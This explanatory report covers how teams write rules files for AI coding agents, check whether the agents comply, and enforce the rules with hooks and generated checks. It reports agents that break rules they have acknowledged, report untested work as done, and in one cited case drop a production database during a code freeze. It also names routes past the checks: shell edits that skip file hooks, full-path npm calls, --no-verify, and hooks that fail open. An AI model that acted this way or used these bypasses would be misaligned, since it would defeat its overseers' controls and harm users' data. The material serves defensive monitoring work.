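# Monitoring AI Coding Agents' Compliance with Project Rules and Revising the Rules After Incidents

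## Project rules for coding agents and how they are checked and revised

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (a software project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task. Teams that use coding agents write rules about which tools to use, which checks to run and which actions need a person's approval. The teams then have to check whether the agents follow the rules, and decide what to change when an agent gets something wrong.

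### Agents, harnesses, sessions and rules files

A coding agent makes changes itself, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person must copy into place. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the source files involved, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The language model receives the result of each action and chooses the next, and a single task can take dozens of actions.

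A language model on its own produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, supplies its context, runs its commands and applies permissions. Anthropic's glossary gives the example "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it", and OpenAI's Codex CLI is another harness. A team can therefore either write a rule into the model's context or enforce it with a gate, a control outside the model that blocks an action regardless of the model's output.

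Each new session with a coding agent starts without the previous session's conversation, so a developer's correction in one session has no effect in the next unless someone, or the harness's own note-taking feature, saved it. The harness does store each session's messages, commands and command results in a file on disk. This file is called the session record, and for many rules it is the only evidence of what the agent did.

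Project instructions are usually carried from one session to the next in a rules file, a text file that the harness loads when a session starts. The two most common names are CLAUDE.md, which is for Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, an open format that OpenAI contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The maintainers of AGENTS.md say on its site that over 60,000 open-source projects use it. The format has no required sections. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists useful things to include: where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change is complete.

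### Why an agent that can code still needs rules

A coding agent cannot infer a project's rules from general programming skill, because the rules vary widely between projects. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 823 mandatory, machine-checkable rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. Only 12 of the 823 had a close counterpart in another project. Some rules contradict each other. For example, the web framework Django requires an issue number in each commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change), while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one.

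Passing the tests does not show that an agent followed the project's rules either. In one run that Dang and colleagues describe, an agent's patch fixed a Django bug and passed the full test suite. But the patch checked a true-or-false value with `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`, so a human reviewer would have sent it back.

People who join a project learn its rules from reviewers over weeks. An agent starts from nothing each session, so someone has to write the rules down. Anthropic advises developers to add an instruction when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, when code review catches something the agent should have known, when they retype a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing an instruction down does not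 ensure that the agent follows it, which is why people measure compliance.

### What rules files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) gives the broadest picture. Its census covers all 22,854 public repositories that GitHub's search returned on 16 October 2026 with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), activity in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. The share rose with popularity, to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars.

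The percentages about content refer only to the quarter of repositories that have such a file. Zarzycki treated each repository's files as one instruction set and used a small language model to split the text into 341,852 statements. A larger model then classified the statements in a sample of about 1,200 files. The main figures come from the 992 repositories whose files the larger model classified completely, weighted to represent all the repositories with files.

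On that basis, 98.2% of instruction sets contain at least one rule rather than only describing the project. Rules cover the code and its artefacts in 88.7% of repositories, the workflow in 85.4% and the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%. The typical set is short, with a median of 818 words, and about half its statements are rules. The most common specific subject, found in 49.7% of repositories, is how the agent should verify its work before declaring it done.

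Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Zarzycki classified 60 statements himself before seeing the models' answers. Excluding statements that only referred to commands or files, he agreed with the models on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases, but on its subject area in only 43–50%. The 98.2% figure is therefore fairly reliable, since a set needs only one rule to count. The finer breakdowns depend on how the models interpreted the files, and another reader might classify the statements differently.

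Projects edited 81.8% of these sets of files at least once after creating them. However, 74.0% of directives come with no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in the text. Maintainers can therefore seldom tell from the file whether an old rule still serves a purpose.

Project rules cover security less often than building and testing. *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study of 2,303 files by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, found build and run commands in 62.3% of files and security content in 14.5%. Zarzycki applied the same categories to his sample of newer, more popular repositories and estimated 28% for security. The two populations differ too much to read this as a trend, but security is a minority topic in both.

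### Three kinds of rule, and an example project

For monitoring, it is useful to sort rules by what a person must look at to see whether the agent obeyed. An artefact rule sets out what the finished code, commit or document must look like, so a person can check compliance from the finished work alone. A process rule sets out steps the agent must take while it works, or how it must take them. Often only the session record shows whether the agent complied, because tested and untested code can be identical. A restraint rule requires the agent to refuse, stop or hand a decision to a person.

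Open-source communities' policies on AI contributions include restraint rules. Yang and colleagues, in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), coded the policies of 102 communities into 455 norms and sorted the main provisions under four labels: refuse, disclose, verify and hand off. The provisions on refusing and handing off are restraint rules. Those on verifying mostly concern process, and disclosure usually appears as a line in the finished contribution, where anyone can read it.

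The kind of rule also limits what a study can measure. Voria and colleagues work from commits, so they can judge an instruction only if it leaves a trace in the files. Dang and colleagues inspect both the finished contribution and the record of how the agent produced it.

The running example is an invented project, an online shop with web pages, a database of customers and orders, and a test suite. Its AGENTS.md contains four rules.

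| Rule | Kind | When it applies | Where a violation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: use pnpm, not npm | process | the agent installs a library or runs a project script | the commands in the session record; sometimes a stray npm file in the commit |
| R2: interface code must not import from the database layer | artefact | a commit changes interface code | the import lines in the finished code |
| R3: run the test suite before reporting the task done | process | the agent reports a task done | the order of commands and messages in the session record |
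| R4: do not delete data without a person's approval | restraint | an action would delete data | a deletion in the session record with no approval before it |

R1 concerns two programs that both install the outside libraries a JavaScript project depends on. Each program keeps its own list of exact library versions, so a project that uses both ends up with two lists that stop matching. R2 keeps the web pages from depending on the details of the database, so a developer can reorganise the database without breaking the pages.

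The third column of the table matters for measuring compliance. Dang and colleagues split each rule into a precondition (when it applies) and a required behaviour, and their programs can return "not applicable" as well as "followed" or "broken". The compliance rate is the share of applicable cases, those in which the precondition holds, where the agent followed the rule. Suppose the shop's agent works through ten sessions, two of which involve one deletion each, and it asks for approval for only one of the deletions. Its compliance rate on R4 is one in two. Counting the eight sessions in which R4 didn't apply as compliant would inflate the rate to nine in ten.

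### The cycle of checking and revision

In outline, a team that takes its rules seriously goes through seven steps. Here they are for R3, with invented details.

1. Write the rule. A reviewer finds that the agent has called a broken checkout page finished, and the team adds R3 to AGENTS.md.
2. Deliver it. The harness loads the file at the start of each session.
3. Observe. The harness stores session records, and the team keeps them.
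4. Judge compliance. A check (a program that decides whether a particular rule was followed) looks in each record for the test command between the last edit and the final report. For rules that no ordinary program can decide, a team may use a judge model, a language model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict.
5. Analyse the failures. Someone opens the sessions that failed the check and finds that the test suite takes forty minutes, while the harness cuts off any command after ten.
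6. Change the rule, or something else. Stronger wording would do nothing here. The team splits the test suite into shorter parts.
7. Test the change. The team reruns some of the same tasks with and without it.

Real teams tend to build parts of this process. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a loop at Microsoft in which the agent writes code and goes through a checklist, then a person reviews the result. Each accepted comment that points to a repeatable mistake becomes a rule for later sessions. Each rule in the paper's schema includes its origin, scope and rationale, whereas most of the directives in Zarzycki's census give no reason. Of the first 18 behavioural rules, 7 came from human reviewers, 3 from production errors, and the rest from automated reviewers and the agents' own analysis. The Microsoft team watched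 for repeats of old mistakes but had no comparison group without the rules, so the loop lacks the seventh step.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 agent failures, nearly all from a six-week period, in a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. The agents could add log entries freely, but any change to a rule or check needed his approval. He later replayed five of the failures with and without their fixes. Step 6 often led to a fix outside the rules file. He responded to 23 of the 118 failures by adding or editing a written rule and to 38 with code, such as scripts and automatic checks. For the other 57, he only corrected the faulty document or record.

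*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, of whom 77.78% said they change rules to correct AI errors. The paper also examined 1,540 rule changes in open-source projects, where the largest groups were new context (29.17%) and enrichment of existing context (26.59%). The two findings may be compatible, because a developer may well respond to an error by adding context without recording the error in the project's history.

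### Violations and incidents

A rule violation occurs when an agent does not follow a rule that applies. An incident occurs when an agent's action causes harm or nearly does. Either can occur without the other.

Rule violations and harm do not always occur together. If the shop's agent installs a library with npm, it violates R1, but no harm results if a developer deletes the stray file the same afternoon. If the agent asks permission to delete old orders from the test database and a developer says yes, it has followed R4, but the shop still loses its orders if a wrong setting has connected the session to the live database. Claude Code can restore files that the agent edited, but Anthropic warns that the same mechanism cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. Dang and colleagues cite a case that involved both a violation and harm, in which an agent dropped a production database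 during an explicit code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system.

Of the 118 failures Aliabadi logged in one repository, he classed 4 as rule violations, 6 as destructive or risky actions, and 48, the largest group, as out-of-date documentation. These proportions are rough because each failure received only one label, which hides any overlap, and the log omits violations that nobody noticed. Even so, a team that looked only for broken rules would have missed most of the failures.

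### Four views on what should carry the weight

People who agree on all of this still disagree about where to focus their effort, as R4 illustrates. Some would improve the written guidance by stating what counts as data and as approval, explaining why the rule exists, and revising the text whenever an agent misreads it. Others would turn as many rules as possible into automated checks, so that a program flags every deletion without approval and nobody has to rely on the model's attention to a sentence in a file. A third group would have people review the records of what agents did, with help from models, because the next accident may involve something no rule covers. A fourth group would not give the agent a password that can delete customer data.

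Most teams combine these. Public repositories often contain no agent configuration beyond a rules file, according to research that Cai and colleagues review, but such projects commonly also have tests and human reviewers. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and points users to harness settings for anything that must hold regardless of what the model does. The dispute is over which of the four to rely on most.

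## The case for written guidance that people keep improving

Adding a sentence to a rules file takes a minute and needs no new software. If the shop's agent empties a test database, a developer can clarify R4 in AGENTS.md within five minutes, and every later session that loads the updated file starts with the clearer rule. A written rule can also call for judgement. Any new colleague would understand "If you are not sure whether a command deletes data, ask", but nobody can write an ordinary program that decides whether the agent should have been unsure.

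The companies behind the harnesses encourage people to work this way. Anthropic advises developers to add a rule after a repeated mistake, and claims that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently. OpenAI keeps an AGENTS.md in Codex's own repository. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* that this file lists the exact test commands to run after each kind of change, instead of a general instruction such as "write tests". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends that teams measure these files and maintain them like any other configuration. It draws partly on its author's own systems, which include a rules file that also records the ways agents have failed.

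A correction helps the rest of the team only if someone adds it to the project's shared file. Anthropic gives "always use pnpm, not npm", which is R1, as an example of something a developer might ask Claude to remember. Claude Code saves such a request in its own notes, which stay on that developer's machine.

### How a rule reaches the model

In Claude Code, a rule takes this route:

1. At launch the harness gathers instruction files from the broadest scope to the narrowest: the organisation's file, the developer's personal file, then the project's files.
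2. For the project's files, it looks in the working directory and every directory above it. It joins everything it finds, outermost directory first, and no file replaces another.
3. It passes the text to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the harness's own standing instructions).
4. During the session, it adds a subdirectory's file when the agent opens something in that subdirectory. It also adds path-scoped rules, which a team has limited to certain files, when the agent opens a matching file.

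The most local project instructions therefore come last, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they take precedence. If a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude may follow either.

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts at the project's top folder and walks down to the directory where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each directory. A file called AGENTS.override.md takes priority over an AGENTS.md beside it. OpenAI's *Customization* also describes a global file for the developer's own preferences. OpenAI says files closer to the working directory override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt", but this is weaker than it sounds, since the model still receives both instructions. By default, Codex stops adding files once their total size reaches 32 KiB. Because it starts from the top, it leaves out the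 files nearest the work.

These details can determine whether the agent receives the shop's four rules at all. Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any directory above it. A developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes therefore stops R1 to R4 from loading in their own sessions, unless they change a setting or import the shared file. This behaviour is also new. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still instructed users to create a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md, because Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md by itself. Before rewriting a rule that the agent ignored, a team should therefore check that the rule loaded. The command `/context all` lists the files loaded at launch, and a team can also set Claude Code to log which instruction files it loads, when and why.

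When a conversation approaches the model's limit, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, then reloads the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder from disk. Subdirectory files and path-scoped rules are part of the conversation, so the summary replaces them too, and they reload only when the agent next opens a matching file. An instruction that a developer only typed into the chat can't be reloaded because it isn't stored in a file. Anthropic advises removing the path limit from any rule that must survive summarization, or moving the rule to the top-level file, where R4 clearly belongs.

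### McMillan's test of size, position, number of files and conflict

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of instructions affects compliance. In a rules file, he told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, which no agent would do by accident. He justified the rule in the file as a requirement of an internal audit system. He ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, using five coding tasks, and a program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. In the sessions without a rules file, none of 1,669 functions had it, so the compliance elsewhere came from the rule.

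The rates below are for the main project and the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions in most conditions.

| What McMillan varied | Settings | Functions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md; with AGENTS.md; with two subdirectory files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
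| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the effect of any of the three combinations of features he tested. The evidence for no effect is stronger for some features than for others. For size and conflict, Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about ten to one and nineteen to one respectively. For position and number of files, the data only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points. The test of size was the least sensitive, with a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

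McMillan showed that adding a contradictory instruction didn't lower compliance with his target rule. But the added instruction told the agent to keep comments out of function bodies, so every `// @tracked` comment broke it. A team with two contradictory rules will still find one of them broken all the time.

The task, the model and the project all affected compliance more than layout did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Under the same setup, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, in 54.9%. On the second, larger project, Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7%. A team therefore can't assume that a compliance rate measured on someone else's project, or with its own previous model, will apply to its current work.

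The largest effect McMillan measured was a decline in compliance within sessions. Each further function the agent wrote came with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, on average. At that rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later. The decline was uneven, however, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. On the analytics page, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) dropped from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. In sessions with any omission, the median first omission was at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so he wants others to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

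The comment rule needs no judgement, applies to every function and takes the agent almost no effort to follow. Agents can fail at harder rules in other ways, such as misjudging whether the rule applies. McMillan says it is an open question whether the results transfer to a rule like "always run the test suite before reporting completion", which is practically R3. He also ran every session from a single prompt, with no developer replying, so the study doesn't show how rules fare in long conversations with summaries. I take the null results as decent evidence that a team needn't worry much about which line a simple rule sits on, and the absolute rates as evidence only about the comment rule.

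### Whether rules files make agents better or cheaper

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) focused on whether agents finished tasks, which is a separate outcome from whether they followed rules. They tested four pairings of harness and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had committed rules files. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real GitHub issues, from projects without such files. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

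Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and raised cost by about 19% on average. Model-generated files did slightly worse than no file, which could also be chance, and raised cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* states in the abstract of another version that context files "tend to reduce task success rates", but the figures for developers' files don't support that claim.

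The extra cost came partly from agents following the rules. Agents with a rules file ran more tests, searched more files and used more of the project's own tools. They ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. This is about the closest available evidence for a rule like R1, although it doesn't count how often agents used the wrong tool.

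For *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests (proposed code changes) from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, median running time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens (the units of text the model writes) fell by 16.6%. The researchers inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't measure whether the code was correct.

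Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Lulla and colleagues' headline figure counts only output tokens. Median total tokens, which include everything the model reads, rose by 1.3%, while the mean fell by 9.9%, so much of the saving came from a few runs with high token use. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost. The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues allowed at most 100 changed lines, while some of the changes used to build the other benchmark ran to well over a thousand.

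In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) proposes that the choice of agent explains the conflict, because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and its average cost went up. In 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, Khatri found no measurable effect of the files on correctness, but he used at most 17 tasks, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

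A detail in Khatri's data suggests a better explanation. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This was an exploratory result from five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But it makes sense that a file saves time when it contains a fact that the agent would otherwise take a long time to discover. General descriptions of the codebase seem to help little. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents given these descriptions didn't reach the relevant files any sooner.

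The lack of a measured effect on task success is a weaker argument against written rules than it seems, because the benchmarks score whether code passes tests, not whether the agent followed the project's rules. The cost is still a reason to avoid filling the file with material that the agent can find for itself.

### Short files and emphatic wording

Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and says that longer files reduce adherence. In *Claude Code Memory*, dsebastien cites HumanLayer, a company that keeps its main file to about 60 lines. McMillan's results don't support either threshold, since compliance was slightly higher at 500 lines than at 25. However, he measured one rule surrounded by padding, and results may differ for a file with 80 rules that all need the agent's attention. He also didn't test files of several thousand lines.

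There are still good reasons to keep the file short. The harness loads every line in every session, people have to maintain it, and old lines become inaccurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a document in its author's own systems that gave three inconsistent counts of the same library's contents. Claude Code now has a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that looks for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist, and proposes edits for a person to accept.

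The evidence that emphasis helps is weaker. A post on DEV Community advises developers to repeat important rules and label them "CRITICAL". In *Context Tiering for Claude Code*, sohit wrote the same rule three times and found that it made no difference. Neither is a controlled test. McMillan's rule always contained the word "MUST", so he can't say whether capitals help. His agents still left out the comment in roughly a third of cases, which shows that capitals alone don't ensure compliance.

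The case for specific rules is stronger, though indirect. Agents used particular tools when the file named them, and a person can tell far more easily whether an agent obeyed "run `npm test` before committing" than whether it obeyed "test your changes".

### The shop's four rules, rewritten

Someone who holds this view might redraft the shop's AGENTS.md like this:

- **R1.** "Install libraries with `pnpm add` and run scripts with `pnpm run`. Do not use npm. It creates a second list of library versions, and the two lists drift apart."
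- **R2.** "Files in `src/ui/` must not import from `src/db/`. Get data through `src/services/`. If no function there fits, add one."
- **R3.** "After your last edit and before you report a task done, run all four parts of the test suite, one at a time. The full suite takes forty minutes and will time out. Report what passed and failed. If you could not run a part, say so and do not call the task done."
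- **R4.** "Ask before you delete data. This includes emptying or dropping a table, removing a column and resetting any database, test databases included. Show the command and the database it will run against, then wait for a yes. A yes covers that command only. If you are not sure whether something deletes data, ask."

R1 lists the commands and explains the reason for the rule, so that the agent can handle a case nobody listed, such as a tutorial that recommends npm. R2 gives a permitted way to get the data, because an agent told only what is forbidden still needs the data to build its page. R3 includes the fact about the forty minutes, which the team learned from failed sessions. R4 has been expanded the most. It defines deletion and approval, and it requires the agent to name the database, which gives a person the chance to notice that a test session is connected to the live shop.

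All four stay in the top-level file. R2 could move to a file in `src/ui/`, but Codex would then miss it in any session that starts from the top folder. Maintainers can record the incident behind a rule in an HTML comment in a CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes the comment before the text reaches the model.

### When the model reads a rule and breaks it

Careful drafting cannot guarantee compliance. In 112 of McMillan's sessions the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, yet 28% of the functions in those sessions still lacked the required comment. Better wording can fix a misunderstanding, but it is hard to see how it would help an agent that has just acknowledged the rule.

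Defenders of written guidance can reply that most lapses are easy to fix. A developer deletes the stray npm file, or a reviewer sends back the forbidden import, and somebody improves the wording of the rule that failed. Building a control for every such rule would take more work than fixing the lapses. This argument is persuasive for R1 and R2, as long as someone reviews the code. It is less persuasive for R3, because the finished code doesn't show that tests were skipped, and nobody can correct a lapse they don't know about.

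The reply fails for R4 because rewriting the rule five minutes after the agent has deleted the customers' orders doesn't restore them. Preventing the deletion requires a gate. In Claude Code, this can be a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session.

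## The case for turning rules into automated checks

A rules file cannot confirm that the agent followed it, and McMillan points out that without other tooling, a missed instruction may go unnoticed. Supporters of automated checks want a program to look for missed instructions. Suppose the shop's agent tries to run `npm install stripe` in an unattended overnight session. A check on R1 blocks the command and returns a message such as "Use pnpm add instead". The agent then runs the right command, and no reviewer has to find a stray npm file later.

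An ordinary program gives the same result on the same input every time, whereas McMillan's agents often followed a rule in one function and broke it in another. Programs also keep up with agents, which can change code faster than people can review it. They can also report a mistake while it is still easy to fix. If a page imports from the database layer, the agent should find out after that edit, before it copies the pattern into ten more pages.

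Many rules can become automated checks. Voria and colleagues found that they could turn most instructions that leave an observable trace into scripts. Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write checks for all 823 of their mandatory rules, but they had selected those rules for being machine-checkable, so the complete coverage is less impressive. They deliberately wrote no checks for another 166 rules that only say what contributors "should" do.

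### Where a check can run

A team can place a check at several points between the agent's first command and the moment the project accepts the change. In the table below, continuous integration means a server that builds and tests each proposed change.

| Point | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a command or edit | the proposed action and the current files | the action's effects, including what a script does once it runs | block it, or ask a person |
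| After a file edit | the file's new contents | the rest of the change, if the agent hasn't written it yet | send the agent a message |
| When the agent stops | the session record and all changed files | what happens to the work afterwards | send the agent back to work |
| At commit | the whole set of changes in the commit | the commands that produced them | refuse the commit |
| In continuous integration | the committed code, built and tested on a clean machine | the session | fail the build |
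| Before merge | test results and reviewers' approvals | the session | refuse the merge |

A check on R2 can run at the time of the edit or later, because the forbidden import stays in the code. A check on R4 has to run before the command. For R3, continuous integration can run the test suite itself, which protects the main version of the shop, but by then the agent may have reported untested work as done, and a person may have acted on the report.

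The points also differ in how easily an agent can bypass them. An agent, like a developer, can skip the usual commit-time check with Git's `--no-verify` option. Skipping a check in continuous integration normally requires a visible change to the project's configuration.

### Hooks in Claude Code and Codex

Harnesses provide the points inside the session through hooks. *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing the software that coding agents install, describes hooks as deterministic control, because the harness runs them whether or not the model would have chosen to. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events that can trigger one. An R1 hook in Claude Code would work like this:

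1. The agent proposes a shell command, and the harness fires an event called `PreToolUse`.
2. A filter in the settings file selects shell commands that start with `npm`. For anything else the hook doesn't run.
3. The harness starts the team's script and passes it the command, the working directory and the path of the session record.
4. The script finishes with exit code 2, which blocks the command, or with exit code 0 and no output, which leaves the decision to the normal permission settings. It can also return a structured answer: allow, deny, ask a person, or defer.
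5. If the script blocked the command, the model receives the script's message in place of the command's result and can try again.

`PostToolUse` hooks run after an action and can only give feedback on it. `Stop` hooks run when the agent finishes responding and can make it continue working. A hook can also pass the event to a model to judge, which suits rules that need interpretation. Anthropic's *hooks guide* includes a script that blocks edits to a list of protected files, including `package-lock.json`, where npm records package versions. The shop could use this script as a second control for R1.

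Hooks fail in ways that a team might not expect. Most programs signal an error with exit code 1, but Claude Code normally lets the action go ahead when a hook returns that code. It does the same when the hook's script crashes, times out or doesn't exist because someone mistyped its path. A team can now set `onFailure` to `block` so that a broken hook stops the action. A hook attached to the file-editing tools also doesn't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) confirmed a bypass of this kind in a directed test of its own enforcement script, and recommends file-system permissions as the fix.

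Codex has similar events. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* called the pre-action hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", since Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. At the time, the hook caught only simple shell calls. It also didn't support the answer "ask", so a script that returned it counted as failed and the command went ahead. A team that copied an approval hook from Claude Code would have had no approval step. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the August release added hooks that run in the background and hooks that call tools on connected servers. A background hook can be used for logging but can't block an action, because the agent doesn't wait for it.

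### How ContextCov translates a rules file

Writing a script for every rule by hand takes time, and somebody has to update the scripts whenever the rules change. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that generates the checks from the rules file.

1. ContextCov parses the Markdown file into a tree. Headings form the branches, and each paragraph, list item or code block is a leaf.
2. For each leaf it keeps the heading path, meaning the chain of headings above it. Sharma's example is "Use pytest" under "Testing" under "Backend". Without the path, a check might require pytest for front-end code as well.
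3. A language model rewrites the leaf as a statement that makes sense alone, such as a rule that backend tests must use pytest.
4. The model assigns the statement to one of four kinds of check.
5. Claude Code writes the check as a Python program, tries it on samples from the repository and revises it if it seems to flag innocent code. ContextCov then tests that the program parses and runs. For rules that no program can decide, Claude Code writes instructions for a judge model instead.
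6. ContextCov saves every check in a file beside the original wording, and developers can read, edit or disable each one before it takes effect.

| Kind of check | How it reaches a verdict | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Command | examines a command's arguments and environment before it runs | blocks the command |
| Source pattern | searches the parsed code for a forbidden construction | returns the file, line and rule to the agent |
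| Import structure | searches a graph of which module imports which | returns the offending file and rule to the agent |
| Judge model | a model reads the rule and the changed code | warns, without blocking |

Sharma's own sample rules include near-copies of R1 and R2, so both go through the process easily. R1 becomes a command check. To run `npm`, a shell searches a list of directories for a program with that name. ContextCov puts its own directory first in the list, with a small wrapper in it that is also called `npm`. The wrapper runs the check, and since R1 forbids npm, it prints the rule and exits with an error. For a permitted command, the wrapper finds the real program and passes the arguments on. An agent that called npm by its full file path would bypass the wrapper.

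R2 becomes an import check. ContextCov reads the import statements in the shop's code and records which modules each module imports. The check looks for modules in `src/ui/` that import from `src/db/`. If the agent has just added such an import, the check reports the file and the rule to the agent, which can then fetch the data through `src/services/` instead.

The English sentence leaves open decisions that the program has to settle. The services are supposed to import from the database layer, so a check that followed chains of imports would flag every correct page, while one that looked only at direct imports would pass them. R2 also doesn't mention TypeScript imports that bring in only type definitions and disappear when the code is compiled. Another decision is whether to check old code. Across the twelve projects in Sharma's evaluation, the generated checks flagged 5,435 possible violations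 that already existed. ContextCov can restrict source and import checks to the current changes, which keeps an agent with a small task from trying to clean up the whole repository.

### Why R3 and R4 need something else

Agents typically violate R3 by never running a test command, so there is nothing to intercept. ContextCov's command checks receive the command, its arguments and its environment, but not the session history. This limitation matters well beyond the shop because many projects in Zarzycki's census have a rule like R3.

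Researchers have built tools that check rules about the order of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a constraint called `Before`, which permits one tool call only if another has already happened. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks recorded tool calls using linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It also says that systems which intercept calls do little reasoning over several steps. A check for R3 must confirm that the tests ran after the last edit, not just at some point before the report.

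A `Stop` hook can apply that condition:

1. When the agent finishes a response, the script reads the session record and finds the last change to the code. If there is none, the rule doesn't apply. The agent may only have answered a question.
2. The script looks for all four parts of the test suite after that change.
3. If a part is missing, the script refuses to let the agent stop and returns a reason, for example "Part 3 has not run since your last edit to the checkout page". The agent continues with that reason in its context.

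Anthropic warns that the harness writes the session record with a delay, so the newest messages may be missing when the hook runs. The hook receives the final message separately, and a team could use another hook to log each edit and test run as it happens. The redrafted R3 also lets an agent stop if it admits that it couldn't run a part, so the script has to recognise an honest admission, either directly or through a judge model. The script must also avoid sending the agent back endlessly. It can do this in Codex by checking a flag passed to `Stop` hooks, which shows when a hook has already sent the agent back.

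R4 differs because it allows deletion once a person agrees. Blocking every deletion would be stricter than the rule, and a warning afterwards would come too late. The suitable response is "ask", which makes Claude Code request the user's approval before running the command.

The hard part is recognising a deletion. A script can easily find `DROP TABLE` in a database command, but it will have more trouble with `node scripts/tidy.js` when the agent wrote `tidy.js` earlier and the deletion is inside that file. Anthropic describes the filter that selects commands for a hook as best-effort and recommends the permission system for anything the agent must never do. Sharma likewise says that ContextCov is meant for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes and doesn't replace a security sandbox. For R4, a hook helps with the obvious cases, but a team that wants more protection has to restrict what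 the agent's database account can do.

### The test on 300 tasks

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python repositories. The project versions in the benchmark predate rules files, so a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each repository from its contributor guides, style settings and test configuration. ContextCov turned the 12 files into 788 checks. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source harness, running GPT-5.2.

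Each task ran in three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the rules in its prompt. In the second, which Sharma calls reflection, a critic model (Claude Opus 4.5) compared the agent's patch with the rules and returned comments. In the third, the comments came from ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback lasted up to five rounds. The fourth row below combines Sharma's pass rate and violation count.

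| | Prompt only | Reflection | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches with no flagged violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Flagged violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Tasks solved with no flagged violation | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |
| Median time per task | 185 s | 379 s | 240 s |

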